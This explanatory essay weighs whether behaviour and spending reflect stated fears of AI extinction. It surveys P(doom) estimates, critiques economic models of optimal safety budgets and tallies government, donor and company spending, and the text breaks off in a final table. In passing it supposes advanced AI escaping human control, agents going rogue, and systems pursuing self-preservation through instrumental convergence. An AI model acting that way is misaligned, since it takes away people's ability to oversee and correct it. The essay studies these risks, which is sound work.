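# Do people and institutions act as if AI were an existential threat? Spending, saving and priorities under catastrophic risk

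## What behaviour can show about belief in a catastrophe

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. A catastrophic risk is a risk of harm on a global scale, whether or not humanity could recover. A pandemic that killed one person in ten would be catastrophic, and one that killed everyone would also be existential. Nuclear war, pandemics and large asteroids are the older examples. Many researchers now add advanced artificial intelligence, because systems more capable than people might escape human control or make extremely powerful weapons easy to obtain. They often express their view of the danger as P(doom), the probability that AI causes extinction or a comparable disaster. People who use the term differ on which disasters count as comparable and on the date by which the disaster would have to happen.

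In September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from the AI company Anthropic and warned that the leading companies were gambling with humanity's future. Evan Hubinger, who works at Anthropic on aligning AI systems with human values, publicly agreed and put the chance of human extinction from AI within the next decade above 10%, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* compared this to Boeing's head of safety announcing before take-off that the next generation of aircraft had a one-in-ten chance of ending in catastrophe. Few people would board after hearing that, yet the companies go on building AI, most people work, save and vote much as they did before, and governments spend little on countering the danger. Public disbelief does not obviously explain this, since 63% of American adults in a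 September poll for Politico, reported by the newspaper Kommersant, saw a real risk that AI would destroy humanity.

Some observers conclude from the lack of action on AI risk that people do not care, and others that people who say they are worried do not believe it, but the same inaction cannot prove both. The investment writer Klement, in *Preventing the Terminator Scenario*, cites a model that would justify spending almost a third of GDP on the risk, and takes the absence of any such effort as proof that society lives carelessly in the moment. The LessWrong essay *You Can't Really Bet on Doom* discusses a familiar retort to worried people, which is that they would not be saving for retirement if they really thought humanity was doomed.

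### Terms for belief, risk and value

A stated preference is what a person says he wants, fears or would pay when nothing depends on the answer. A revealed preference is what an observer infers from a choice that required giving something up. For example, a person states a preference when he tells a pollster that flying frightens him, and reveals one when he drives for twelve hours to avoid a flight.

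Expected value weighs each outcome by its probability, so a 10% chance of losing $1,000 has an expected cost of $100. With 8.3 billion people alive, a 10% chance of extinction has an expected toll of 830 million deaths. Economists express such a toll in money by starting from willingness to pay, the most that someone would give up to obtain a benefit. If a person would pay $100 to remove a 1-in-100,000 chance of dying, dividing the payment by the risk gives $10 million. This is called the value of a statistical life, and US policy uses a figure of about that size. It measures how people trade money against small risks, not how much they would accept in exchange for certain death.

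The hazard rate is the probability that an event happens in a given year if it has not happened already. A 10% risk spread evenly over ten years is a hazard rate of slightly more than 1%. The discount rate is the yearly rate at which a benefit loses value by being delayed. At 3% a year, $100 due in thirty years is worth about $41 now. A person who thinks she may not be alive to collect the money has reason to value it even less. If a hazard of 10% a decade lasted all thirty years, the $100 would be worth about $30 to her now.

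A public good is a benefit that everyone receives whether or not they paid for it. A mission that deflected an asteroid, for example, would save even the people who refused to fund it.

### What a choice leaves open

Suppose someone considers giving money or time to make a disaster less likely. By her own reckoning the gift is worth making when

*cut in the probability × badness of the disaster × discount for delay > cost*

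where the cost includes everything else she wanted to do with the money or the time. An observer learns only whether she gave. If she did not, the left side was probably too small for her, but the observer cannot tell which term made it small.

The probability of the disaster matters in the formula only because it limits how much an action can reduce the risk. A 10% risk can fall by at most ten percentage points. Suppose a $1,000 donation lowers the chance of extinction by one in a trillion. If the donor values her own life at $10 million, her share of the benefit is worth a thousandth of a cent. At the same value per life, some 340 million Americans together would gain about $3,400, which is more than the donation. But she has almost no selfish reason to give, whether she puts the risk at 1% or at 50%.

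Personal preparations, such as spending savings early, do depend on the probability directly, though often weakly. Take an accountant of thirty-five who sincerely believes that AI has a 10% chance of killing everyone within ten years, and who keeps her job, her pension contributions and her usual vote. Several explanations would fit:

- She sees nothing that one accountant could do to change the odds.
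- In nine cases out of ten she will need the pension.
- Spending the money now would bring her little. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI: Practical Advice for the Worried*, points out that the returns to moving consumption forward shrink fast, and that even on very short timelines the debts can catch up with the borrower.
- She already lives as she would if time were short. A university teacher who replied to the forum post *Are you living in accordance with your stated AI timelines* thought the risk from AI "or something else" high and would still "carry on like I always do", with family and a job the teacher loved. (The teacher's parents also own four houses in a Swedish forest.)
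- She hopes that AI will cure a disease she has, and accepts the gamble.
- The belief has made her impatient. Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Paradox of Doom*, model awareness of extinction risk as a source of impatience, and argue that acknowledging the risk reduces the incentive to prevent it.
- She has never connected the number with her plans.
- She does not believe it, and said 10% because a pollster wanted a figure or because her friends say 10%.

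Only the last of these is disbelief. Her conduct is identical under all eight.

Actions that require sacrifice are also ambiguous evidence of belief. The Czech site SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* reported that Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind puts the chance of extinction at 10% or more and stays at his laboratory because he thinks his work directly reduces the risk. Coxon shared the fear but left, so employment alone doesn't reliably show what someone believes about the risk.

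A person's estimate of the risk also does not determine what they want done about it. In December 2024, AI Impacts, a research group that has surveyed AI researchers since 2016, asked them which pace of AI development would make them most optimistic about the next five years. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports that 34% chose faster than the present pace, 34% slower and 29% the present one. Half of the researchers in the same survey gave AI at least a 10% chance of causing extinction or a comparable loss of human power. Some worried researchers may therefore still want development to continue, so a company's decision to keep developing AI does not show that its staff doubt the risk.

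Behaviour is better evidence of belief when an observer knows more about the other terms in the formula. A government can change the odds far more than an accountant can, so its failure to act is harder to explain by helplessness, though it may still doubt that any available measure would work. If two groups face the same costs and options, and differ only in how likely they think the disaster is, a difference in their behaviour is also a reasonable sign that the belief matters.

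### How likely the experts think it is

To judge whether people act on their beliefs about AI risk, we need some idea of what those beliefs are, and the published estimates come from different questions. The main AI Impacts question is about human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", with no deadline; *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) gives its results for 2023. In February 2026 the organisers of a conference for leaders in AI safety and existential risk put a similar question to attendees, with a deadline of 2100, and 59 of them agreed to publication. In May and June 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel of AI experts about a less final outcome, a catastrophe in which AI kills more than 10% of the world's people within five years; *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports the results. In *The problem with P(doom)*,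 Harford (2026) describes a project in which AI systems do the forecasting.

Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel prize for his work on neural networks, gave his figure to the BBC in September 2026, according to International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) quotes Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists the figure for Yann LeCun, a prominent AI researcher and sceptic.

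| Who | Outcome | Period | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or similarly severe, permanent disempowerment | None set | Median 5%, mean 16.2% |
| AI researchers, December 2024 | The same | None set | Median 10%, mean 18.3% |
| AI safety leaders, February 2026 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment | Before 2100 | Median 25%, mean 34% |
| Expert panel, if AI progress is slow | AI kills over 10% of people | By 2030 / 2050 / 2100 | Median 0.08% / 1% / 2% |
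| Expert panel, if AI progress is rapid | The same | By 2030 / 2050 / 2100 | Median 1% / 5% / 10% |
| AI forecasting systems | AI kills roughly a billion people | By 2030 / 2050 | Under 0.5% / under 5% |
| Hinton | AI kills all humans | Within a decade | 10% "not unreasonable" |
| Amodei | Something goes "catastrophically wrong" on the scale of civilisation | None stated | 10–25% |
| LeCun | "Doom", not defined | None stated | Under 0.01% |

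Amodei's range does not refer specifically to extinction, though people often quote it beside figures that do. The period each estimate covers matters just as much. If the risk is spread evenly over each period, Hinton's 10% in a decade is about 1% a year, while the safety leaders' 25% before 2100 is about 0.4% a year, so the larger figure implies the smaller annual risk. The even spread is only a simplifying assumption. By November 2026, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), the most alarmed forecasters had moved their worst fears from perhaps a decade away to the next few years, based on premises that other specialists strongly dispute.

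The medians also depend on who answers. People who lead AI safety organisations mostly chose the work because they took the risk seriously, so a high figure from them is unsurprising. About 10% of the researchers whom AI Impacts contacted in 2024 replied, and the survey probably under-represents those at the leading companies, who publish less than they used to. A median can also hide disagreement. Hanania's *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* gives quartiles of 1% and 25% for a December 2024 survey, apparently the AI Impacts one. Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof* reported that the newspaper Svenska Dagbladet had asked 50 Nordic researchers and experts about the risk of extinction or a comparable loss of control before 2050. Three mathematics professors answered 60–80%, others called the risk low, and a further group said that nobody knows enough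 to estimate it.

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, traced disagreement about existential risk among 111 AI specialists to two views of AI. Some saw future AI as a tool that people can switch off, and others saw it as an agent that may acquire drives of its own. Only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence, the prediction that advanced systems with very different goals will pursue the same sub-goals, such as self-preservation. The least worried specialists were also the least familiar with such ideas. Field concludes that explaining the ideas better would help, but the correlation could also exist because people who are already worried read more about the subject.

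### Why these numbers are judgements

Hinton himself told CNN that giving such figures is "just making a wild guess", according to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all*. AI as Normal Technology's *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy* explains why it is hard to do better. An insurer can estimate a driver's risk from the record of similar drivers, but there is no such record for extinction by AI. The proposed substitutes, such as the extinction of animal species and the industrial revolution, reveal nothing about whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it. There is also no reliable theory from which to deduce the probability, as there is for a die, so only subjective opinion remains. Forecasters can ordinarily build up a record by setting a deadline and waiting, but Harford calls this method "not wholly satisfactory" when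 the prediction is the death of all humans. He sees more promise in forecasts of smaller AI disasters, because people would survive to check them.

Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* objected that the framing of the AI Impacts survey inflates the danger. AI Impacts replies in its *FAQ* that it randomly assigned respondents to three wordings in 2023 and that each produced a median of 5% or 10%. This answers the charge that a single phrase produced the result, but not the broader objection, since all three wordings put the idea of extinction into the respondent's head. Portfolio notes that when other researchers asked more than 4,000 of their colleagues an open question about AI, only 3% named existential risk as their main concern. Both results can be accurate, because a person may grant a 10% chance when asked and seldom think about it otherwise.

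*AI as Normal Technology* names asteroids as the exception among existential risks because they are a purely physical system. Astronomers can date craters, catalogue the objects that cross the Earth's orbit and calculate their paths. The impact that ended the age of the dinosaurs happened about 66 million years ago, which suggests, very roughly, a one in tens of millions chance each year of a collision that size. A single event is weak evidence, but smaller craters and telescope surveys narrow the estimate, and specialists who disagree can settle the matter with observations. For AI, the estimates listed in *The AI Risk Spectrum* range from LeCun's figure to the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy's 99.9%, which is about ten thousand times as high.

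"Low probability, high impact" describes an asteroid strike well but may not fit AI. LeCun's estimate is low, and so is the expert panel's 0.08% by 2030 under slow progress, but a hazard of 1% a year is not. It is about a hundred times the average person's chance of dying on the roads, which HuffPost's *Η Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη θα μας αφανίσει;* puts at roughly 0.01% a year worldwide, and governments go to great lengths to reduce road deaths. The probability of an AI catastrophe is disputed, so calling it low means taking a side. Someone who shares LeCun's estimate and changes nothing is acting consistently, but the same inaction is puzzling in people who would themselves put the probability at 10%.

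## How much spending cost-benefit models would justify

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), the Stanford economist Charles Jones tries to calculate the right amount with the methods governments use for road safety and clean air. He starts from a $10 million value of a statistical life, which implies that an American would pay $100,000 to avoid a 1% risk of death. That is more than a year's GDP per person (about $85,000), and it counts only people alive now. Turning this figure into a budget also requires an estimate of how much risk the money would remove.

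### Jones's model

One typical person stands for everyone in the model. Over the coming period, which Jones takes to be ten years, she has an income *y*. She spends *x* of it on mitigation, meaning anything that makes extinction less likely, and consumes the rest, *c*. At the end of the period extinction happens with probability δ(*x*), which falls as *x* rises. If it does not happen, she has the rest of her life ahead of her, with a value *V*. She chooses *x* to make this sum as large as possible:

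*u(c) + (1 − δ(x)) × β × V*

Here *u(c)* is the satisfaction, or utility, that she gets from consumption, and β is the discount for delay. Moving a dollar from consumption to mitigation lowers the first term and raises the second. She should go on moving dollars until the last one does exactly as much good as harm, which economists call the first-order condition:

*u′(c) = −δ′(x) × β × V*

On the left is the satisfaction she loses by consuming one dollar less. On the right is the drop in the probability of extinction that the dollar buys, times the discounted value of the life it protects. Multiplying both sides by *x* and dividing them by *u′(c) × c* turns the condition into one about shares. If *s* is the share of income that goes to mitigation, then

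*s/(1 − s) = elasticity of risk to spending × risk × value of remaining life relative to consumption*

The elasticity is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. Jones suggests it is at least 0.01, so that 1% more spending would lower a 1% risk to 0.9999%. For the last factor, he divides $10 million by the $56,000 that the average American consumes a year, which gives about 180. The product is 0.01 × 1% × 180 = 1.8%, and Jones concludes that spending at least 1.8% of GDP could be optimal.

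The full model replaces the fixed elasticity with a curve:

*δ(x) = (1 − φ)δ₀ + φδ₀e^(−αx)*

In the model, δ₀ is the risk without any spending, φ is the share of that risk that spending can remove, and α measures how fast spending removes it. In the baseline case, the risk is 1% and half of it is removable. Spending a year's GDP would remove half of the removable part, cutting the risk from 1% to 0.75%, and spending a second year's GDP would remove half of the removable risk that remained. Jones also assumes that a dollar matters four times as much to someone whose consumption has halved.

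With these values, optimal spending is 15.8% of GDP a year for ten years. It falls to 8.3% if the risk is 0.5%, and to 5.9% if spending can remove only a fifth of the risk. If the typical person also cares about as many future people as are alive today, it rises to 29.5%, probably the "almost a third of GDP" that Klement cites.

Because his inputs are uncertain, Jones ran the model 10 million times with randomly drawn values. He drew the risk from between 0% and 2%, the share of that risk that spending could remove from between 0% and 100%, and the value of a life from between $5 million and $15 million. Optimal spending averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% in 65.1% of the runs and zero in 33.1%. These results depend on the ranges he chose. When he let the risk go up to 10%, the average rose to 20.7% and the share of runs in which optimal spending was zero fell to 12.8%.

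The results come from the March 2025 working paper, and Jones repeated them in slides that August. The abstract of his published chapter has the same main figures and includes the claim that spending at least 1% of GDP a year is justified in most cases. One per cent of US GDP is about $310 billion a year. Jones told Gilson (2026), who described the work for Stanford's business school, that "the right number is way bigger than anything we're spending now".

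### When the answer is zero

Spending nothing is optimal when even the first dollar costs more than it is worth. On Jones's curve the first dollar lowers the risk by αφδ₀, so the answer is zero when

*α × φδ₀ × βV/u′(y) < 1*

The part after α is what people would pay to eliminate the removable risk, about 60% of a year's GDP in the baseline case. Jones approximates α as 5 by multiplying ten years by one half, the share of the removable risk that spending a year's GDP would eliminate. The product is 3, well above 1. If the risk were 0.1%, or if spending were only a fifth as effective, the product would fall below 1 and the best budget would be zero. The zeros in the simulations therefore come from runs with a small risk, ineffective spending, or some of both.

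The result also depends on the shape of the curve, on which the first dollar removes barely more risk than the trillionth. In practice, a few cheap measures might remove a good deal of risk before the returns fell off, and some spending would then be justified even where the formula gives zero.

### A problem with the ten-year period

Jones's results follow from his equation, but the baseline result is inconsistent with his own figures. The average American would give up 15.8% of $85,000 a year for ten years, or about $134,000, to cut the risk from 1% to 0.67%. If her life is valued at $10 million, that cut is worth about $33,000 to her, a quarter of what she would pay. Even removing the whole risk would be worth only $100,000.

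The cause seems to be a mismatch of units. The term for the effectiveness of spending covers ten years of payments, while the figure of 180 compares the value of a life with a single year's consumption. A life is worth 18 times ten years' consumption. The same correction applies to the 1.8% example. In *Discussion of "How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?"*, Danial Lashkari, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, writes that sum in dollars as 0.01 × $100,000, or $1,000 per person. That is 1.8% of one year's consumption, but spread over a decade it is $100 a year.

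The table shows the full model's results when costs and benefits cover the same ten years and Jones's other assumptions stay the same. He reports results for risks up to 2%, and the results for the two higher risks follow from his formula.

| Risk of extinction within ten years | Optimal share of GDP a year, Jones's formula | The same, with matching units |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 8.3% | 0 |
| 1% | 15.8% | 0 |
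| 1%, also valuing as many future people as are alive today | 29.5% | 4.9% |
| 2% | 23.2% | 0 |
| 5% | 32.6% | 8.3% |
| 10% | 39.5% | 15.8% |

When the model's units match, people who cared only about themselves would spend nothing against a 1% risk in every selfish variation Jones reports. Most of his simulated runs would probably also give zero spending, since their average risk is 1%. Spending becomes worthwhile at a risk of about 2.4%. So the model doesn't support Jones's claim that a 1% risk justifies large budgets "even without placing any value on the welfare of future generations", at least if spending is as ineffective as he assumes.

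It does support large budgets for anyone who accepts the higher risk estimates. Hinton's estimate of a 10% risk within a decade would justify spending about a sixth of GDP. The AI Impacts medians are harder to convert into a budget because they have no deadline.

A cruder test does not need the curve. Spending 1% of GDP for ten years costs each American about $8,500. At $10 million a life, that is worth spending if it lowers the risk of extinction by at least 0.085 percentage points, which is about a twelfth of a 1% risk but less than a hundredth of a 10% risk. The spending is therefore justified if about $3 trillion over a decade could reduce the risk by that much. It may well do so, but the model can't show whether it would.

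### The comparison with Covid-19

Jones also argues from the response to the pandemic. The United States gave up about 4% of GDP, mostly because people and businesses cut back their activity, in response to a disease with a mortality rate of about 0.3%. Many experts think the risk from AI is at least as high, so a similar sacrifice might be worthwhile. According to Jones, a model he built with Robert Hall and Peter Klenow in 2020 justified a much larger sacrifice, valuing avoidance of the pandemic at 28% of GDP based on an early mortality estimate of 0.44%.

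The episode shows that a rich country will accept a large economic loss when many people might die. But it is a weak guide to the right amount, as Jones admits, because the pandemic was short and there is little reason to think that a 4% loss was optimal. Four per cent of GDP is about $3,400 a person at today's incomes. Complete protection from a 0.3% risk of death would have been worth $30,000 a person, but the protection was incomplete, and 1.3 million Americans died. Nobody can work out the cost of each life saved without knowing how many more people would have died if everyone had carried on as normal.

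The 4% was also only partly voluntary, since governments closed many businesses and some people were too ill to work. People who chose to stay at home immediately lowered their own risk, whereas a person who pays for AI safety hardly changes hers, so the pandemic doesn't show what she would pay voluntarily. Lashkari adds that Covid deaths and the costs of the response were well defined, while the danger from AI is more speculative and it is less clear what the money would be spent on. He suggests climate change as another parallel, and by his figures the United States spends between 0.6% and 1.2%, apparently of GDP, on mitigating and preventing it.

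### Cost-benefit analysis without future generations

Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, also conclude that the United States spends too little, but they call for much smaller sums. Longtermists are particularly concerned with humanity's distant future, and many of them hold that extinction would be terrible mainly because it would prevent an enormous number of future lives. Shulman and Thornley argue that a democratic government can't easily base its spending on this premise, because many voters don't accept it. They add that if it is right, it would justify extreme sacrifices from people alive today for minuscule reductions in risk, and voters would throw out any government that demanded them.

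Shulman and Thornley think ordinary cost-benefit analysis is enough to justify spending to prevent catastrophes that kill at least 5 billion people. The philosopher Toby Ord put the risk over the next century at 10% for AI and 3% for engineered pandemics, counting only existential catastrophes, and at 5% for full-scale nuclear war. Together these give about 17% a century, or 1.85% a decade if the risk is constant. An average American would then have about a 1% chance of dying in such a catastrophe within ten years, roughly ten times their chance of dying in a car accident.

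They propose a package of measures that includes prototype vaccines, monitoring of waste water for new pathogens, arms control and AI safety research. It would cost less than $400 billion over a decade. They assume that it would cut the risk of a global catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points, and work out the benefit as follows:

- A cut of that size saves about 181,500 American lives in expectation.
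- At $7 million a life, the bottom of the range that the US Department of Transportation uses, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion.
- Discounting at 7% a year for ten years brings this down to $646 billion.
- About 80% of the benefit, or $517 billion, goes to Americans who are already alive.

The package passes a cost-benefit test even with a low value of life and a high discount rate. With the Department's main value of life of $11.8 million, a discount rate of 3% and a risk reduction of 0.5 percentage points, which Shulman and Thornley consider more realistic, the benefits are more than twenty times the costs.

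The assumed cut in risk is the weak step in the argument. To defend it, they ask the reader to imagine a great many worlds like ours and judge whether the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand. They find this plausible but have no measurements to support it. On their cautious assumptions, the package breaks even at a cut of about 0.06 percentage points, so at 0.05 its costs would exceed its benefits.

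The package is also mostly for pandemics. Shulman and Thornley itemise about $320 billion of costs, of which AI safety and governance account for at most $10 billion. The pandemic measures would be worth the cost even if they only prevented diseases as bad as Covid-19, which cost the United States $16 trillion by one estimate. There has been no comparable AI disaster to weigh against the cost of AI safety research. But on the cautious assumptions, spending $10 billion would be worth the cost if it cut the risk of a global catastrophe by only about 1.5 in 100,000. A modest AI budget is therefore much easier to defend than spending 1% of GDP.

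### How much risk the benefits of AI would justify

Jones's spending model assumes that companies will build advanced AI. In an earlier paper, *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), Jones considered whether the benefits are worth the danger. He imagined an AI that raises economic growth to 10% a year but carries a one-off chance of killing everyone. With logarithmic utility, where every doubling of income adds the same amount of satisfaction, people should accept a risk of up to 33%. With more aversion to risk, the limit drops to 2% or less, because extra consumption soon adds very little satisfaction and, as Jones remarks in his slides, rich people would rather have more years to enjoy what they own. If AI also cured diseases and halved death rates, even the more cautious would accept a 25% risk, since the danger of dying from AI would replace the danger of dying from cancer.

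Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, ask the same question for AI that does all valuable work better than people and takes over the running of the economy. They imagine a benevolent planner who compares growth of 1.75% a year without such AI to much faster growth with it. For growth of 30% and a discount rate of 3% a year, the highest chance of immediate extinction that the planner would accept depends almost entirely on risk aversion:

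| Risk aversion | Highest acceptable chance of extinction |
|---|---|
| 0.7 | Anything short of certainty |
| 1 (logarithmic utility) | 45% |
| 1.5 | 0.28% |
| 2 | 0.001% |

The text of the paper gives the third figure as 0.0028%, but its table gives a probability of 0.0028, which is 0.28%. When risk aversion is above 1, utility has an upper limit, so even unlimited wealth cannot make up for a sizeable chance of losing everything. Growiec and Prettner prefer values above 1 because most studies of individual behaviour find them. But they warn that nobody knows whether a value estimated from people's saving and investment decisions also describes how much risk humanity should take with its survival.

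They conclude that the planner would pay a great deal to reduce the risk, even if its risk aversion is low enough to make the gamble attractive, and that the world is investing alarmingly little in safety. The first conclusion is convincing if one accepts the set-up. The second also depends on how much of the risk the money would remove. The amount people would pay to eliminate a risk is only an upper limit on a sensible budget, and spending close to that limit makes sense only if it would remove most of the risk.

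### Several catastrophes at once

AI is one of several dangers that might deserve a budget, and Ian Martin and Robert Pindyck, in *Averting Catastrophes* (2015), found that a society cannot assess such dangers one at a time. In Jones's model, if programmes against pandemics and nuclear war had already taken half of everyone's income, losing another dollar would reduce wellbeing four times as much as it would at full income, so an AI programme that passed the cost-benefit test by itself might fail. Saving people from AI is also worth more if other measures have protected them from a nuclear war that would otherwise probably kill them.

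Jones could include the other dangers in his discount factor, and he expects they are too small to change his results much. His expectation is reasonable for dangers of about 1%. The cost of addressing them is harder to dismiss, because a country that spent 16% of GDP on AI could not easily spend as much on each of three other threats. Shulman and Thornley's package avoids this problem because it covers three threats for $40 billion a year, a little over 0.1% of GDP.

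### What the money would buy

The justified budget depends heavily on how much risk a dollar removes, and nobody has measured this for AI. Jones says an elasticity of 0.01 "seems plausible", and Lashkari's slides put two question marks over the number. Shulman and Thornley's package would remove roughly twenty times as much risk per dollar as the first spending in Jones's baseline case. The two calculations don't strictly conflict, because the package covers three threats and uses the cheapest measures available, while Jones describes an economy-wide effort. But both figures are guesses, and a twentyfold difference is easily enough to change the justified budget from zero to a large amount.

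Uncertainty about the size of the risk might be a reason to spend more. Lashkari raises the possibility of ambiguity aversion, which means planning for the highest probability of disaster that one cannot rule out. A planner who could not choose between LeCun's 0.01% and Hinton's 10% would then act on the 10%. This is cautious, but it makes the budget depend on the most alarmed expert's estimate.

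The $10 million value of a life may not hold for large risks. Researchers usually derive it from changes of about 1 in 10,000 in the chance of dying, using evidence such as the extra pay that people demand in dangerous jobs. Shulman and Thornley's package changes each American's risk by about 5.5 in 10,000, which is not far outside that range. But a 1% risk is a hundred times the usual size, and a 10% risk is a thousand times. If willingness to pay rose in proportion to the risk, an American would pay $1 million to escape a 10% risk, and most Americans don't have $1 million. Jones's full model partly corrects for this, because each further dollar of sacrifice hurts more than the last.

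Other considerations would raise the value. Extinction would also kill a person's children and end everything she hoped would outlast her. Lashkari asks whether human extinction is the same as the death of every individual, and Growiec and Prettner cite a reason to think people would treat it as worse. A population can recover from deaths that strike its members separately, so evolution should have made people more averse to a danger that strikes everyone together. The value of a statistical life also doesn't measure what people would pay to avoid permanent disempowerment, which everyone might survive, so one can't simply put the AI Impacts medians, which include disempowerment, into Jones's formula.

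The most effective mitigation may not involve spending money. Jones lists slowing down, investing in safety research, and concentrating on narrow AI, for instance for medicine, as possible strategies. His model cannot represent slowing down, because it assumes that income arrives at the same rate whatever people do about safety. Lashkari points out that most of the proposals in a well-known paper by the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio and colleagues would affect AI development itself. The sacrifice would then be waiting longer for AI's benefits. If AI would raise growth from 2% to 10% a year, a one-year delay would leave incomes about 7% lower in every later year, and some people would die of diseases that AI might have cured in time.

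A delay would also give researchers time to learn. The typical person in Jones's model chooses her budget once, but a government can change course as evidence comes in. Jones mentions work by Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman, which found that adopting a powerful technology later can be best if its harms are irreversible. The same reasoning might favour holding back some of the safety budget until researchers know what works. A government that postponed advanced AI by a year might therefore do more about the risk, and give up more for it, than one that spent 1% of GDP on research, though almost none of that sacrifice would appear in its budget.

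## What governments, donors and companies spend

Governments and donors are spending roughly $1.9 billion on AI safety in 2026, according to published figures. Jones thinks the United States alone could usually justify spending one per cent of its GDP, which is about 160 times as much. Philanthropists provide nearly all of the $1.9 billion, and the government institutes in Britain and the United States provide only about $100 million. AI companies also pay for safety work and may well spend more than everyone else combined, but they rarely disclose how much.

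### Government institutes

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests the most powerful AI models and studies how to make them safer. Mint's *AI oversight*, an opinion column from September 2026, calls it the best-funded agency of its kind and puts its yearly budget at about £66 million. The government had set aside £240 million for it in the 2025 spending plan, according to Civil Service World's *Spending Review*. In October 2026 the government promised another £120 million ($161 million, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*). HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026), which announced the new money, does not specify a period for it. The money would raise AISI's yearly budget by about 60% if spread over three years, or nearly triple it if spent in one.

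The same Budget includes £165 million for AI and biosecurity, most of it for a laboratory that will use AI to detect biological threats. According to Professional Security's *Budget comments* (2026), the Budget also includes £40 million for a National Agentic Security Unit, which will investigate and respond to incidents in which AI agents go rogue. The $1.9 billion excludes all this new British money because the government can spend little of it before 2027.

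The American counterpart of AISI is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). For fiscal 2026 Congress gave NIST $55 million for AI work, including $10 million for CAISI, according to ARI's *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (2026), in which members of the House ask for more. FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* reports that CAISI also received $10 million in each of the two previous years. Gates and Szakal (2026), in *NIST Budget Update*, put the current figure at $11 million and the White House's request for fiscal 2027 at $28 million. The White House also proposed cutting NIST's total budget by 28%, not counting projects that members of Congress had added. The Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) did not release its version of the relevant bill until 12 November,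 six weeks after the fiscal year began.

Some members of Congress want to go further. One House bill would give CAISI $20 million a year, though its sponsor, Jay Obernolte, told a hearing that the centre would need closer to $100 million. He had offered an amendment for that amount but withdrew it because nobody could yet say exactly what CAISI would need. A broader draft he wrote with Lori Trahan would authorise $100 million a year for fiscal 2027 to 2029, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan ‘Great American AI Act’ draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*. Congress would still have to appropriate the money, because an authorisation only permits spending.

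The European Union's AI Office enforces the EU's rules for advanced models, and its staffing is easier to measure than its spending. Pisonero Hernández's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office* reports more than 140 staff, including over 40 in the AI safety unit. If each of those 40 costs €150,000 a year, which is a guess, the unit's payroll is about €6 million. Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* counts 71 people in the safety and compliance units together and expects about 40 more posts in 2027. Even with those posts, the office would have far fewer than the 160 supervisors that the think tank Pour Demain recommends by 2030, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*.

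### Donors

The largest donor is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, whose money comes mainly from Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. In *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, the head of this grantmaking reports that Coefficient Giving committed $168 million to AI safety in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and expects it to commit more than $1 billion in 2026. In August 2026 it committed $352 million, slightly more than in all of 2025.

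Coefficient's first reason for the increase is that transformative AI, meaning AI with a large and lasting effect on living standards or human survival, may arrive within a few years. Its head of grantmaking now expects it sooner than before. Here spending has changed with belief, in an organisation that has both the money and a mandate to use it. But Coefficient also expects other donors to bring in large sums soon, and wants research groups to be big enough by then to use them well.

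The *AI safety funder bulletin*, a digest for people seeking grants, lists what the other donors expect to give in 2026. Longview Philanthropy, which advises wealthy donors, comes second with $350 million, followed by the OpenAI Foundation with $250 million and the Swiss non-profit Macroscopic with $100 million. The total for all funders, including smaller ones, is about $1.8 billion, more than three times the 2025 total. The bulletin warns that many of the numbers are best guesses and that some money may be counted twice. Longview's figure is double its total for the first half of the year, and the OpenAI Foundation's is an estimate based on its announcements.

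### Companies

None of the leading AI companies is known to publish a yearly safety budget. In 2023, OpenAI promised 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to a team working on the control of superintelligent AI, but *Fortune* later reported that the team never received anything close to that. The sums companies disclose are mostly contributions to other people's projects. According to the UK government's press release *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*, OpenAI gave £5.6 million to AISI's alignment research fund, which totals over £27 million. OpenAI and Anthropic will also supply Britain's new biosecurity laboratory with up to £200 million in credits for using their models, although the credits probably cost the companies less than their face value.

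The Emerging Technology Observatory at Georgetown University counted about 30,000 articles on AI safety from 2017 to 2022, about 2% of all AI articles. This is only a rough guide to safety's share of research inside companies, which could be higher or lower, because universities wrote many of the articles and companies keep much of their work private.

Spending on building AI is much better documented. Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft planned about $725 billion of capital spending for 2026, according to a *Financial Times* count that Tom's Hardware reported. The total includes some spending that is not for AI, but AI accounts for most of the recent growth.

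| Who | Year | Amount | What is counted | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | 2026 | £66 million ($89 million) | Yearly budget, without the extra £120 million | Mint |
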